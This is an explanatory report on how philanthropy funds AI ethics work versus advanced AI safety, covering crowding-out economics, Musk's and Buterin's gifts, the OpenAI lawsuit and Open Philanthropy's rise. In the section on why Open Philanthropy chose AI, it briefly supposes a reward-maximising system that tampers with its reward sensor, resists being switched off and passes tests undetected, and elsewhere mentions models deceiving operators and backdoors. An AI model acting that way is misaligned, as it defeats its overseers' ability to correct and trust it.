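# Funding for near-term and long-term AI safety work: the donors and the competition between the two agendas

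## The two kinds of AI safety work and how they could compete for money

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety, broadly defined, is work to stop AI systems from harming people. Some of it deals with harm from systems already in use, such as a hiring program that marks down women's applications, a face-recognition match that sends the police to the wrong house, or software that sets an exhausting pace for warehouse staff. Other work deals with disasters that far more capable systems could cause, up to human extinction. Both kinds of work depend partly on gifts from foundations and wealthy individuals. Since at least 2016, critics have complained that worry about future disasters distracts from present harm.

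Work on present-day harms, often called AI ethics, includes research, advocacy and legal work on damage done by AI systems already in use. One example is the Distributed AI Research Institute, which works to prevent harms from AI. Timnit Gebru founded it after Google pushed her out over a paper on the problems of large language models (the technology behind chatbots), as Campos and Schiff recount in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*. Another example is the model card, a short document in which a developer reports what a model is for and how well it performs for different groups of people.

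Advanced AI safety is research and policy work on catastrophic risks from more capable AI systems. People often call it existential-risk work, meaning work on risks of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. One example is SERI MATS, a training programme that pairs aspiring researchers with experienced mentors for six months. Another is the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit founded by former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano, which set up an organisation to audit the systems that AI companies build.

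Researchers in the two fields mostly work separately. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 AI safety papers. Injustice, facial recognition and the lack of any way to appeal an automated decision came up only in the ethics papers; catastrophic risk and backdoor attacks (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) came up only in the safety papers. About 95 percent of all the papers did not seriously engage with the other field or combine its concerns with their own. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) found a similar divide among authors, with 83 percent of co-authorship links in 6,442 conference papers staying within one field. Roytburg and Miller sorted papers by counting keywords, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh relied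 on a language model for their 95 percent, so neither figure is exact, but the agreement between such different methods is some evidence of a real divide. Neither study examined funding, and researchers who never write papers together can still apply to the same foundation.

### Why "near-term" and "long-term" are poor labels

Many writers call the two agendas "near-term" and "long-term". Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argue that these words run together four separate differences:

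- **Capabilities:** whether the work concerns today's AI systems or much more advanced ones.
- **Impacts:** whether it concerns effects on society now or far into the future.
- **Certainty:** whether the harm is well understood or speculative.
- **Extremity:** whether the work covers harms of every size or gives priority to the very largest.

Each of these is a matter of degree, and a project can be near one end on capabilities and near the other on impacts. For example, Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices from current algorithms could lead to irreversible inequality, a question about existing technology with consequences that might last for generations. They place most of their own research on the distant effects of fairly ordinary AI, and say that others have neglected this area, partly because it fits neither the near-term nor the long-term label. They put the AI Now Institute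 in New York firmly at the present-day end on both capabilities and impacts, while the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford worked mostly on distant impacts, but from AI systems of every level of capability.

This confusion has muddled real debates. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni cited a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon to rebut the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had warned that such AI could threaten humanity. But Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone interpret the actual disagreement as being about how important and feasible it is to work on the problem today.

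Grant totals also depend on whether "near-term" and "long-term" refer to an AI system's capabilities or its impacts. Suppose a foundation gives $1 million for a study of how today's welfare algorithms will shape inequality by 2060. An analyst who sorts by capabilities will count the grant under present-day harms, while one who sorts by impacts will call it long-term. The labels can also imply praise or criticism. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, point out that "near-term" can make people who care about discrimination sound short-sighted, although discrimination will persist for the foreseeable future. They add that loss of control over AI, supposedly a long-term problem, could do serious damage within a decade. Sorting projects by the AI system involved and by whether the feared harm is catastrophic avoids some of these problems,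 though borderline cases remain.

### Donors, grantmakers and the stages of a gift

A donor provides the money, and a grantmaker chooses who receives it. In this field, the two are usually separate. The largest example is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its staff choose the grants, but most of the money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. One donor may fund several grantmakers, so the number of grantmakers doesn't show how many donors there are.

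Gifts also pass through stages. A pledge is money that a donor has promised, a commitment is money that a grantmaker has approved for a named recipient, and a disbursement is money that the recipient has received. Suppose a donor pledges 50 million dollars over five years, and by the end of the first year her grantmaker has committed 12 million of it to four organisations and disbursed 5 million of that 12 million. Adding the three figures would count some of the money more than once, and the organisations can pay salaries only out of the 5 million. Comparing pledges for advanced AI safety with disbursements for present-day harms will show a gap even where none exists.

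### How money for one agenda could reduce money for the other

In economics, crowding out happens when one source of funding causes another to fall. The worry with AI is that work on catastrophic risks uses up money, talent and attention that would otherwise go to helping people whom AI systems are harming now. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument. Such crowding out could happen in at least four ways, which require quite different evidence to test.

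The two kinds of work compete in the simplest way when one funder has a fixed budget for both. For example, a foundation with 20 million dollars a year for "technology and society" might move 5 million from discrimination lawsuits to safety research because its board has become alarmed about uncontrollable AI. In *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2021), Scott Alexander accepts that such tradeoffs can happen, as when a charity with a budget for disability has to choose between research on cures and support for disabled people. But he thinks AI is different. Much of the money for advanced AI safety came from Elon Musk and the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker within effective altruism (a movement that uses evidence and explicit reasoning to decide where money and work do the most good). Alexander argues that if they had stopped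 funding AI safety, the fund would probably have turned to nuclear war or pandemics, and Musk to some other project of his own, rather than to work on biased algorithms.

Krakovna (2018) had already made a similar case in *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, describing the funding as "two growing pies that don't overlap very much". Her publisher, the Future of Life Institute, was hardly neutral, since it had received 10 million dollars from Musk. The argument about motives is still a good one for donors who came to AI because they feared extinction, but it does not apply to a government research agency or a general-purpose foundation, which might well fund both agendas out of one budget.

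Competition for staff can also shift funding. If a safety organisation with a rich donor offers twice the salary, a researcher may leave a small non-profit that works on discrimination, and the grants that depended on her expertise may go with her. The non-profit could match the offer, but then the same grant would buy less work. Krakovna thought the loss of researchers negligible, because advanced AI safety was tiny and because people who care about social justice rarely want to work on superintelligence. The point about motives may still hold, but the point about size is out of date because the field has grown a great deal. Campos and Schiff also note that AI companies pay extremely high wages, and a researcher leaving a non-profit for a company is not evidence that philanthropy for advanced AI safety drew her away.

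Governments also fund research and enforcement, and ministers have limited time. If a legislature spends its hearings on rogue AI, it may never fund the agency that investigates discriminatory lending. Bristow and colleagues report this as a standing complaint among critics of advanced AI safety. They also report that some on the other side deny any such imbalance. The dispute became loud and public in 2023. Alexander doubts that worries compete at all. He observes that concern about police brutality probably increases concern about police who fake evidence, and that hardly anyone argues that fear of nuclear war takes attention away from smaller wars. His examples are persuasive about the public's capacity for worry, but less so about legislative committees, which have limited time for hearings.

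Funders can also influence the competition by deciding what counts as the problem, which is harder to see in financial records. Once a large grantmaker defines "AI safety" as preventing catastrophe, a group that audits benefit systems for errors no longer fits the call for proposals, even though people who wrongly lose their income would surely consider that a matter of safety. Other funders may copy the definition. Campos and Schiff say that the scale of Open Philanthropy's grants let it express its strategic preferences and ideology through many channels, from training programmes to new organisations. But a new definition can also change labels without changing the work. If a robustness researcher starts to describe the same experiments as safety research, counting grants by title would wrongly suggest that the work had shifted.

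### How money for one agenda could raise money for the other

The opposite effect, crowding in, is just as possible. A donor motivated by fear of extinction may also fund other work. According to Krakovna, the Future of Life Institute's first grant programme gave some money to current questions, such as the economic and legal effects of AI. Public alarm can also help both agendas. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people experienced leaked data, false information and offensive output first-hand, and anyone who became nervous about AI in general might have supported either agenda.

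Some tools and laws serve both kinds of safety work. Interpretability research, which tries to work out how a model reaches its outputs, could help a rejected loan applicant understand the decision and help an engineer detect a model that is deceiving its operators. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found a wide overlap in topics, including audits, benchmarks and weak regulation. Bristow and colleagues add that the two camps support many of the same policy proposals. A law that requires independent audits could create paid work for specialists of both kinds.

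Researchers in the two fields can study the same topics without working on the same projects. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found only 59 papers that seriously combined the two fields, and none dealt with technical robustness (whether a system holds up under attack or in unfamiliar conditions). Researchers who work across both fields mostly discuss values and governance. A grant for defences against attacks on language models may therefore do little for people working on discrimination, even if both groups list "robust systems" as an aim.

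### The displacement rate

These routes can operate together, so what matters for funding is the net effect. Let P be the funding for work on present-day harms and A the funding for advanced AI safety. The displacement rate is

d = −(change in P) / (change in A)

Each change is the difference between what funders gave and what they would have given if the extra money for advanced AI safety had never appeared. In words, d is the number of dollars that work on present-day harms loses because of one extra dollar for advanced AI safety. Three invented cases, in millions of dollars, show how it behaves:

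| Case | Change in A | Change in P | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foundation moves 10 from present-day harms to advanced AI safety | +10 | −10 | 1 |
| A new donor gives 10 to advanced AI safety and nobody else reacts | +10 | 0 | 0 |
| A new donor gives 10 to advanced AI safety, and the publicity leads others to give 4 to present-day harms | +10 | +4 | −0.4 |

Economists call a d of 1 perfect crowding out, a one-for-one fall, as in IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?* Values between 0 and 1 are likely in practice. If the new donor's 10 million draws away senior staff and the charities they leave lose 3 million in grants, d is 0.3. It can exceed 1 if one fashionable gift persuades several foundations to stop funding work on present-day harms. There is no reason to expect a single d for the whole field, since a dollar from Musk and a dollar from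 a government agency would otherwise have been spent differently.

Displacement is hard to establish because it depends on what donors would have given without the extra money, which nobody can observe. Effective altruists are used to this kind of reasoning about single grants. In an example from Campos and Schiff, Alice receives money for a line of research that ten other teams are also pursuing. The grant achieves much less than her results suggest, because somebody else would probably have found them. Assessing displacement requires the same comparison across a whole field.

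Growth in both A and P therefore doesn't show whether one draws money from the other. Suppose that over three years A rises from 40 to 100 million dollars and P rises from 50 to 80 million. Calculating d from these raw increases gives −0.5, which looks like crowding in. But suppose a famous chatbot had made everyone more willing to give to AI causes, so that without the extra gifts to A, it would have reached 60 million and P would have reached 90 million. The extra gifts then raised A by 40 million and lowered P by 10 million, so d is 0.25. With the same published totals, d would be 0 if P would otherwise have reached 80 million, and −0.25 if it would have reached 70 million.

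Government grants and private donations to a charity can rise together without one causing the other, a problem familiar to researchers who study charities. The economist James Andreoni's *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?* (NBER, 2019) gives the example of a natural disaster, after which the government and private donors both send more to the Red Cross and an analyst could wrongly conclude that the grant attracted the donations. Andreoni reports that his colleague Abigail Payne corrected for this bias and estimated that private gifts to a charity fall by about half of what the government gives it. Using data on more than 8,000 American charities, the two later estimated a fall of about three quarters, partly because charities with a government grant put less effort into raising money. Results in the wider literature are more mixed. *Government support and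 charitable donations* (2017), a review by De Wit and Bekkers, found that about two-thirds of the estimates in earlier studies pointed to crowding out.

The figures of 0.5 and 0.75 are unsuitable as guesses for AI because they describe donors who stop giving to a charity that the government already supports. The two AI agendas are rival causes, and a gift to one does not make the other look well funded. *Lift and Shift* (Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm, 2022) is a closer comparison because it examines how major fundraising appeals affect other charities. Donations to the charity behind the appeal rose and did not fall back later. Donations to other charities also rose, but only because people gave earlier than they would have done, and lower giving afterwards cancelled the gain. Measurements that stopped after a few weeks would therefore have shown crowding in. Charity appeals differ from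 foundations with multi-year plans, but in both cases d depends on how long one waits before measuring it.

### The concentration index

A single donor's decision matters more when there are fewer other donors. The concentration index, which measures this, is the sum of the squares of each funder's share of the total. It is close to 0 when there are many small funders and equals 1 when there is only one.

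Suppose three funders give 60, 30 and 10 million dollars to the same agenda. Their shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the index is the sum of the squared shares, 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. Three equal funders would give an index of about 0.33. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal funders that would produce the same concentration, which here is about 2.2, even though three are present. Squaring gives extra weight to the largest funder, whose departure would hurt the agenda most. Campos and Schiff point out that a movement with a few wealthy donors takes on those donors' risks, as recipients discovered when the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried was disgraced.

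The index depends heavily on whether one counts grantmakers or donors. If the funders giving 60 and 30 million are separate grantmakers spending the same donor's fortune, the donor's share is 0.9 and the index rises to 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. Counting by grantmaker is reasonable for learning how many people judge applications, but assessing the risk that the money stops requires counting by donor.

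## 2015 to 2018: Elon Musk's gifts, and the later dispute over them

Before 2015, a few people in the technology industry funded work on advanced AI safety with small gifts. The oldest organisation in the field is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies how to keep the goals of very capable AI systems in line with human values. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, with money from the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its later donors included Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, and Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype. Even so, MIRI's budget in 2014 was just under $1 million. The Future of Humanity Institute, Nick Bostrom's research group at Oxford, had roughly another $0.8 million for related work.

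The two institutes had less than 2 million dollars between them in 2014. That could not have taken much from work on present-day harms, even if every dollar would otherwise have gone there, which is very unlikely given what the donors cared about. In January 2015 Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute 10 million dollars, more than five times the two institutes' combined total for 2014.

### How the Future of Life Institute gave away Musk's money

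The Future of Life Institute was then a new non-profit in Boston, with Tallinn among its founders. That January it had published an open letter asking for research on how to keep AI "robust and beneficial", and many leading AI researchers had signed. Kumar (2015) reports in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* that the signatures persuaded Musk to give. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which Musk advised, welcomed the gift on 15 January. CSER (2015) announced that most of it would pay for technical research and the rest for work in fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy.

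The Future of Life Institute ran an open competition under rules set out in its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015). Applicants first sent a short summary and a rough budget. A panel screened these and invited the best applicants to submit full proposals, which outside experts reviewed in confidence, much as they would for an American government science agency. A second panel ranked the remaining proposals. Applicants could request about $100,000 to $500,000 over up to three years for an ordinary project, and up to $1.5 million for a new research centre.

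Any project that would make AI more robust or more beneficial was eligible, but the rules gave priority to research that would still matter if AI became far more capable than it was then. Work on near-term problems could also have priority if its solutions were likely to be first steps towards solving long-term problems. Researchers could therefore propose a study of biased lending software, but it would have had to compete on its value for controlling much more advanced systems.

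About 300 teams requested a total of about $100 million, far more than was available, and the reviewers invited roughly a quarter of them to the second stage, according to Future of Life Institute (2015). In July the institute named 37 winners. It planned to give them about $7 million and keep $4 million for later, according to its *$11M AI safety research program launched*. The total of about $11 million consisted of $10 million from Musk and $1.186 million from Open Philanthropy. The institute's later summary, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives the amount awarded as $6.5 million.

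The largest grant, 1.5 million dollars, went to Bostrom's proposal for a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre on AI policy. The other 36 winners received an average of about 139,000 dollars each. Open Philanthropy was surprised that a number of the three-year projects had budgets of around 60,000 dollars a year, less than it expected a single graduate student to cost.

### How many of the projects dealt with near-term questions

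Of the 37 projects, four dealt with employment, legal liability or autonomous weapons. Two more, on financial trading and on a code of ethics for researchers, also had a clear connection to systems that existed or were close to use. The project summaries describe them as follows:

| Lead researcher | Subject | AI systems concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Webb | Taxes and subsidies during a move to a fully automated economy | Future |
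| Moshe Vardi | A one-day summit in Washington on AI and the future of work | Existing and future |
| Peter Asaro | Who is liable when an autonomous system causes harm | Existing and future |
| Heather Roff | What "meaningful human control" of weapons requires | Existing and emerging |
| Michael Wellman | How trading algorithms could destabilise financial markets | Already in use |
| Michael Wooldridge | A code of ethics for AI research, drawing on medicine, driverless vehicles and trading | Existing and future |

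Projects on employment, law and weapons thus made up 11 percent of the winners, or 16 percent with the two extra projects. Their share of the money was probably lower. Vardi's summit received 69,000 dollars and Roff's weapons study 136,000, according to Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*. If Webb and Asaro each received an average project grant, the four got about 7 percent of the 6.5 million dollars. Bostrom's centre alone received 23 percent, for a proposal explicitly about the long-term effects of AI and systems that exceed human abilities in most areas.

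Sorting by subject also makes the programme look more concerned with present-day harms than it was. Webb wrote about employment, but he asked what governments should do if most people eventually became unemployed. Wellman's project fits the category of present-day harms better, because algorithms already dominated trading in many financial assets, but he too was studying a crisis that had not yet happened. Another winner, Owen Cotton-Barratt, set out to model how funders should divide their money between near-term and long-term safety problems. By "near-term" he largely meant preparing for human-level AI that might arrive soon, rather than addressing existing problems such as discrimination in hiring.

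None of the 37 projects had discrimination or surveillance as its subject, although the call for proposals had asked how to protect privacy as AI gets better at interpreting camera footage, phone calls and shopping habits. Some of the technical work could still have helped people harmed by existing systems. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University, for example, proposed to make robots and other AI systems explain their decisions, and Brian Ziebart wanted prediction software to indicate when it was uncertain. Both would be useful to someone disputing an automated decision. But the first large gift to the field mainly served the long-term agenda, with a small amount going to questions that both agendas share.

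### Did the gift take money from anything else?

The institute designed the competition to fund research that would otherwise not happen because it was speculative, long-term or outside the mainstream. It told applicants that a good candidate for its grants would generally be a poor candidate for the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main American funder of basic research. If this design worked, the gift's displacement rate was close to zero. Musk's motives also suggest a low rate, since he gave in response to a letter about AI safety and there is no sign that he was considering a gift to work on algorithmic discrimination instead.

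Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) later assessed what the grants had achieved. Staff thought that nine projects were promising and unlikely to have happened without the programme, and that four others looked especially good for the growth of the field. But eight grants had gone to people or organisations within effective altruism who would probably have pursued similar projects anyway. The staff had low confidence in these judgments and were partly assessing their own work. Still, the evaluation is more believable than one reporting only successes, because Open Philanthropy acknowledged that some of its money may have changed little.

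The review also gave some support to the worry that a grant can change a project's label without changing the work. Open Philanthropy had become more concerned about researchers who mentioned AI safety in their proposals but then carried on with their previous work.

The programme may have had a larger effect on government funding. An NSF official contacted the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who held one of the grants, partly because of the open letter, and Russell pressed for similar language in an NSF call for proposals. Open Philanthropy also suspected that the publicity had contributed to a programme on "explainable" AI at DARPA, the American military's research agency, though it had no specific evidence. The gift attracted funding to safety research if these agencies added new money, but if they took it from a fixed AI budget, other research lost funding. The DARPA programme is especially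 hard to classify as near-term or long-term work, because explanations can help people harmed by bad automated decisions as well as engineers who worry about future systems.

Open Philanthropy supplied only about a tenth of the total but still influenced the choice of winners. One of its advisers, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, sat on the review panel. He argued for 11 proposals that Open Philanthropy thought would otherwise have failed at the first stage. Ten went through, and four of those won grants. Open Philanthropy's contribution also helped fund about eight of the 37 winners, which had been below the cut-off before it decided to contribute. Funding was still highly concentrated, with Musk supplying 89 percent. This gives a donor concentration index of about 0.81, equivalent to 1.2 equal funders.

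### OpenAI's billion-dollar pledge

In December 2015 Musk, Sam Altman and several others announced OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory that would develop AI for the benefit of humanity. Donors including Musk, Altman, Thiel and Amazon's cloud-computing business had together pledged 1 billion dollars. The founders said they expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

Some scholars have since written about the pledged billion dollars as if OpenAI had received it. In a March 2024 blog post, OpenAI said that the non-profit had raised less than 45 million dollars from Musk and more than 90 million from other donors. The total, around 135 million dollars, is between 13 and 14 percent of the pledge.

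The emails that OpenAI published with the post help explain the gap. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman had planned to raise 100 million dollars. Musk urged them to announce a much larger figure so that they would not sound hopeless next to Google, and he promised to cover whatever the other donors did not provide. He fell far short of that promise, giving less than 4 percent of the sum announced to the public. But he gave 38 million dollars, more than the 30 million over five years that Altman had asked him for in 2015, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

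Reports differ on when he paid. Deseret News (2026) dates the 38 million to the years from 2015 to 2017, while Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* places his last contribution four years before he sued in 2024. Either way, the gift was nearly four times as large as the one to the Future of Life Institute. But not all of it should be counted as funding for advanced AI safety, because OpenAI mainly built AI systems and safety research was only part of what the donations paid for. The same applies to gifts from OpenAI's other donors, who from 2017 included Open Philanthropy.

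### The lawsuit over OpenAI's mission

Musk left OpenAI in 2018. By OpenAI's account, he had wanted majority ownership and control of a planned for-profit company, and the other founders refused. OpenAI then set up a for-profit arm without him, and Microsoft eventually invested $13 billion.

In 2024 Musk sued, claiming that he had donated on the understanding that OpenAI would remain a non-profit, and that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by abandoning its mission. OpenAI replied that Musk had recognised the need for a for-profit company (Associated Press, *OpenAI says Elon Musk agreed ChatGPT maker should become for profit*, 2024). It also denied that anyone had promised him it would stay a non-profit.

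The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. One question was whether the founders' early communications with Musk had created a charitable trust, a legal duty to use his gift for a particular public purpose. If so, the court would have to decide whether Altman and Brockman broke that duty when they restructured OpenAI so that its non-profit board no longer had sole control of the business (Fortune, 2026).

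The jury did not rule on the merits of Musk's claims against OpenAI because it found that he had known of the restructuring plans by 2021 and had missed the three-year deadline for suing, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). The nine jurors agreed in less than two hours after 11 days of testimony and argument, according to Fox Business' *Federal jury delivers verdict on Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it on 18 May and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk said he would appeal, arguing that the decision would set a precedent for looting charities.

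The verdict was about timing, and did not settle whether OpenAI had made promises or kept them. Whether a few emails and conversations can oblige a laboratory to remain a non-profit is still undecided. The case does show how little control a donor has once the money has been given. Musk had co-founded the organisation and could afford expensive lawyers, and he still lost. A smaller donor who wanted to keep a safety organisation to its original purpose would do better to put the conditions in a written grant agreement and pay in instalments.

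### Does Musk still fund AI safety?

Musk continued to warn about AI after leaving OpenAI. In March 2023 he signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter asking laboratories to pause the development of the most advanced systems for six months. The letter started a bitter argument about present and future harms. Reuters reported at the time that the European Union's transparency register still listed the Musk Foundation as the institute's main funder. Within months Musk launched xAI, which competes with OpenAI and Anthropic. By February 2026 his rocket company, SpaceX, had acquired xAI, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk slams Anthropic AI models as 'misanthropic and evil'*.

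Musk could afford to pay for independent safety research. The Musk Foundation holds more than 14 billion dollars, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic, Musk outline duelling approaches to AI-era philanthropy*. American foundations generally have to give away about 5 percent of their assets each year, which for Musk's would be around 700 million dollars, or about 70 times his 2015 gift to the Future of Life Institute.

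Musk's most recent large promise, to give one SpaceX share to every child in America in 2027, has little to do with safety. It followed Anthropic's announcement in October 2026 that it would put 5 percent of its shares into a fund for public benefit. Musk replied within hours, "I recommend giving the shares directly to the public," as quoted in The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Commits 5% Of Its Shares For Public Benefit*, and then made his own promise. With about 72 million children and a share price of around 150 dollars, the gift would be worth roughly 11 billion dollars but would use only about 1 percent of his SpaceX shares.

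Musk has only pledged this gift so far, and his record with the billion dollars pledged to OpenAI is a reason to wait for the payment. Ray Madoff, a law professor at Boston College, told Marketplace's *Anthropic and Elon Musk announced big philanthropic plans. But who benefits?* (2026) that Musk could save about 7 billion dollars in tax if he made the gift through a charitable vehicle. Giving every child a share would fund neither safety research nor work on present-day harms.

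Musk's company may employ people on safety, but that is a business expense, not a source of grants for independent researchers. Public accounts of his giving in 2026 show no sign that he is still a significant donor to independent AI safety work. He has probably stopped, although his foundation is large enough that he could become the field's largest donor again within a year.

### Vitalik Buterin's gift to the Future of Life Institute

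In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute a large amount of Shiba Inu, a cryptocurrency that began as a joke. Its creators had sent him the coins without asking, and he also gave many to a Covid relief fund in India. The institute reported that the coins it received were worth about 665 million dollars, more than 60 times what Musk had given in 2015.

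The 665 million figure is the number of coins multiplied by their market price at the time, and the institute could not simply spend it. Suppose a charity receives 1,000 coins that last sold for 1 dollar each, so the gift is worth 1,000 dollars on paper. If buyers will take only 200 coins at 1 dollar and the rest at 50 cents, selling them all raises 600 dollars. The problem is much worse for a gift large enough to move the whole market for a coin, and the price may also fall while the charity is still selling. The amount of cash the institute raised is less well established than the headline value, so the 665 million should not be added to a total of ordinary grants.

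The institute also spends money on more than 35 full-time staff and on campaigning for regulation, so dividing 665 million by a few years would overstate the funds available for grants to outside safety researchers.

Some of the institute's recent grants still go beyond catastrophic risk. It funds fellowships for young AI safety researchers, which pay postdoctoral researchers in America, Britain and Canada 80,000 dollars a year, plus up to 10,000 for expenses, according to Future of Life Institute. The 16 grants that Future of Life Institute (2024) announced include studies of AI in Ethiopian healthcare and in Kenyan maternal care. Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants* includes an award for "Unmasking AI", a project on the ties between large technology companies and governments, ethical risks and wider threats from AI. This project is much closer to the concerns of AI ethics than anything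 on MIRI's agenda, though a few examples cannot show how the institute divides its budget.

Buterin's gift probably diverted little money from work on present-day harms. He had received the coins unexpectedly, and his other large gift from them went to pandemic relief, so the money would more plausibly have gone otherwise to a charity in an unrelated field than to a group that audits algorithms. The gift left the institute as dependent on one fortune as it had been in 2015. Musk's $10 million was enough for one large round of grants and a smaller one, after which the institute needed new donors, but Buterin handed over his coins all at once, so he cannot take back what the institute has already sold if he changes his mind.

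## 2015 to 2022: Open Philanthropy becomes the largest funder of advanced AI safety

By 2016 Elon Musk was putting his time and money into OpenAI, and no comparable private donor was funding independent work on advanced AI safety. Open Philanthropy, which had supplied about a tenth of the Future of Life Institute's first grant programme, replaced him as the field's main funder. By 2023 it had committed about $336 million, more than 30 times Musk's gift to the institute.

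### How Open Philanthropy began

Cari Tuna left her job as a reporter at The Wall Street Journal in 2011 to work full-time on giving away the fortune Dustin Moskovitz had made at Facebook. She spent a year interviewing hundreds of experts, many of whom told her to support causes she felt passionate about, according to Forbes India. Tuna ignored this advice. Most donors are fairly wealthy and healthy, and she thought philanthropy guided by their passions would miss some of the biggest opportunities to help people who are neither.

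She and Moskovitz found allies at GiveWell, a charity evaluator co-founded by Holden Karnofsky. GiveWell's project GiveWell Labs grew into Open Philanthropy, which Tuna made a separate organisation in 2017. GiveWell's staff had been talking to MIRI about AI since 2011, partly because GiveWell's readers were interested. Karnofsky doubted MIRI's view of the danger. In 2012 he argued that advanced AI might first arrive as a tool that answers questions, and only later as an agent that pursues its own goals, which would change how people should prepare.

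GiveWell's early version of *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* warned that staff had not vetted it as thoroughly as GiveWell's usual recommendations. Open Philanthropy's 2015 version, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, concluded that the risks were highly uncertain but plausible, and that the stakes were large enough to justify preparing for them.

Tuna and Moskovitz pay for the grants mostly through Good Ventures and donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts from which donors recommend gifts. A few of the staff who choose the grants have a great deal of discretion. In *Evolution of my views on potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) explained that Open Philanthropy had deliberately designed its process to give major weight to the views of individual leaders and programme officers. He thought this suited "hits-based"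 giving, in which a funder accepts many failures in the hope of a few very large successes. With this arrangement, the field came to depend on one couple's fortune and a few people's judgment.

### Why it chose AI

Open Philanthropy compares causes by importance (how many people a problem affects and how badly), neglectedness (how little others are doing about it) and tractability (how much progress a donor's money could bring). In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Karnofsky applied all three criteria to AI and announced that it would be a major priority that year.

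His argument that the problem was important relied on "transformative AI", which Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined roughly as AI that brings about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He put the chance of it arriving within 20 years at 10 percent or more. Terrorists or authoritarian governments might misuse it, or a system might pursue a badly specified goal so effectively that nobody could stop it. Karnofsky did not think a catastrophic accident was likely overall, but he was comparing expected values, which multiply the size of an outcome by its probability. For example, a problem with a 10 percent chance of mattering and stakes of 50 units has an expected importance of 5, more than a problem that is certain to matter but has stakes of 1.

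He considered these risks neglected because very few people worked on them, even though AI research was a large and well-funded field. Most of the organisations working on them were connected to effective altruism and had little contact with experienced machine learning researchers. Government funders were interested but seemed heavily constrained.

Karnofsky's biggest reservation had long been tractability, since work on a technology that might be a century away could easily be futile. He changed his mind partly because he had come to think transformative AI might arrive sooner, and partly because researchers had shown him technical problems they could study straight away. One concerned systems that learn by maximising a numerical reward, as DeepMind's Atari player learned by maximising its game score. A more capable system with access to the real world might tamper with the sensor that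 reports its reward and then resist being switched off. It could pass every test beforehand because it was not yet clever enough to find this strategy. Karnofsky added that even if the early research came to nothing, funding it would get more skilled people thinking about the problem.

Karnofsky's staff also tried to find people who disagreed. They asked to speak with 35 AI researchers, spoke to 25, and found fewer strong sceptics than they had expected. This evidence is weakened by the fact that a few prominent researchers they suspected of scepticism declined to talk. Karnofsky acknowledged the risk that Open Philanthropy was in an "echo chamber" with its technical advisers and the effective altruism community.

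### The arithmetic of neglectedness

Karnofsky gave no formula for neglectedness. A common way to make the idea precise is to assume that the value of work in an area grows with the logarithm of its funding:

V(x) = k ln x

Here x is the area's total funding, ln is the natural logarithm, and k stands for how important and tractable the area is. Under this assumption, every doubling of funding adds the same value, about 0.69k, whether it takes the area from $10 million to $20 million or from $100 million to $200 million. The value of one extra dollar is the slope, k/x. So if two areas have the same k, but one has $10 million and the other $100 million, an extra dollar does ten times as much good in the first.

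The Centre for Effective Altruism estimated that spending on advanced AI safety in 2017 was about $9 million. The following table shows how quickly the formula reduces the value of further gifts as the field grows from that level, with k held constant:

| Funding already in the field | Value of an extra dollar, compared with 2017 | Value of an extra $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| $9 million | 100% | 0.75k |
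| $40 million | 23% | 0.22k |
| $100 million | 9% | 0.10k |

The $40 million row is realistic because 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation within effective altruism, estimated that the movement spent about that much on AI safety in 2019. If both estimates are right and nothing else had changed, an extra dollar that year was worth less than a quarter of what it had been two years earlier.

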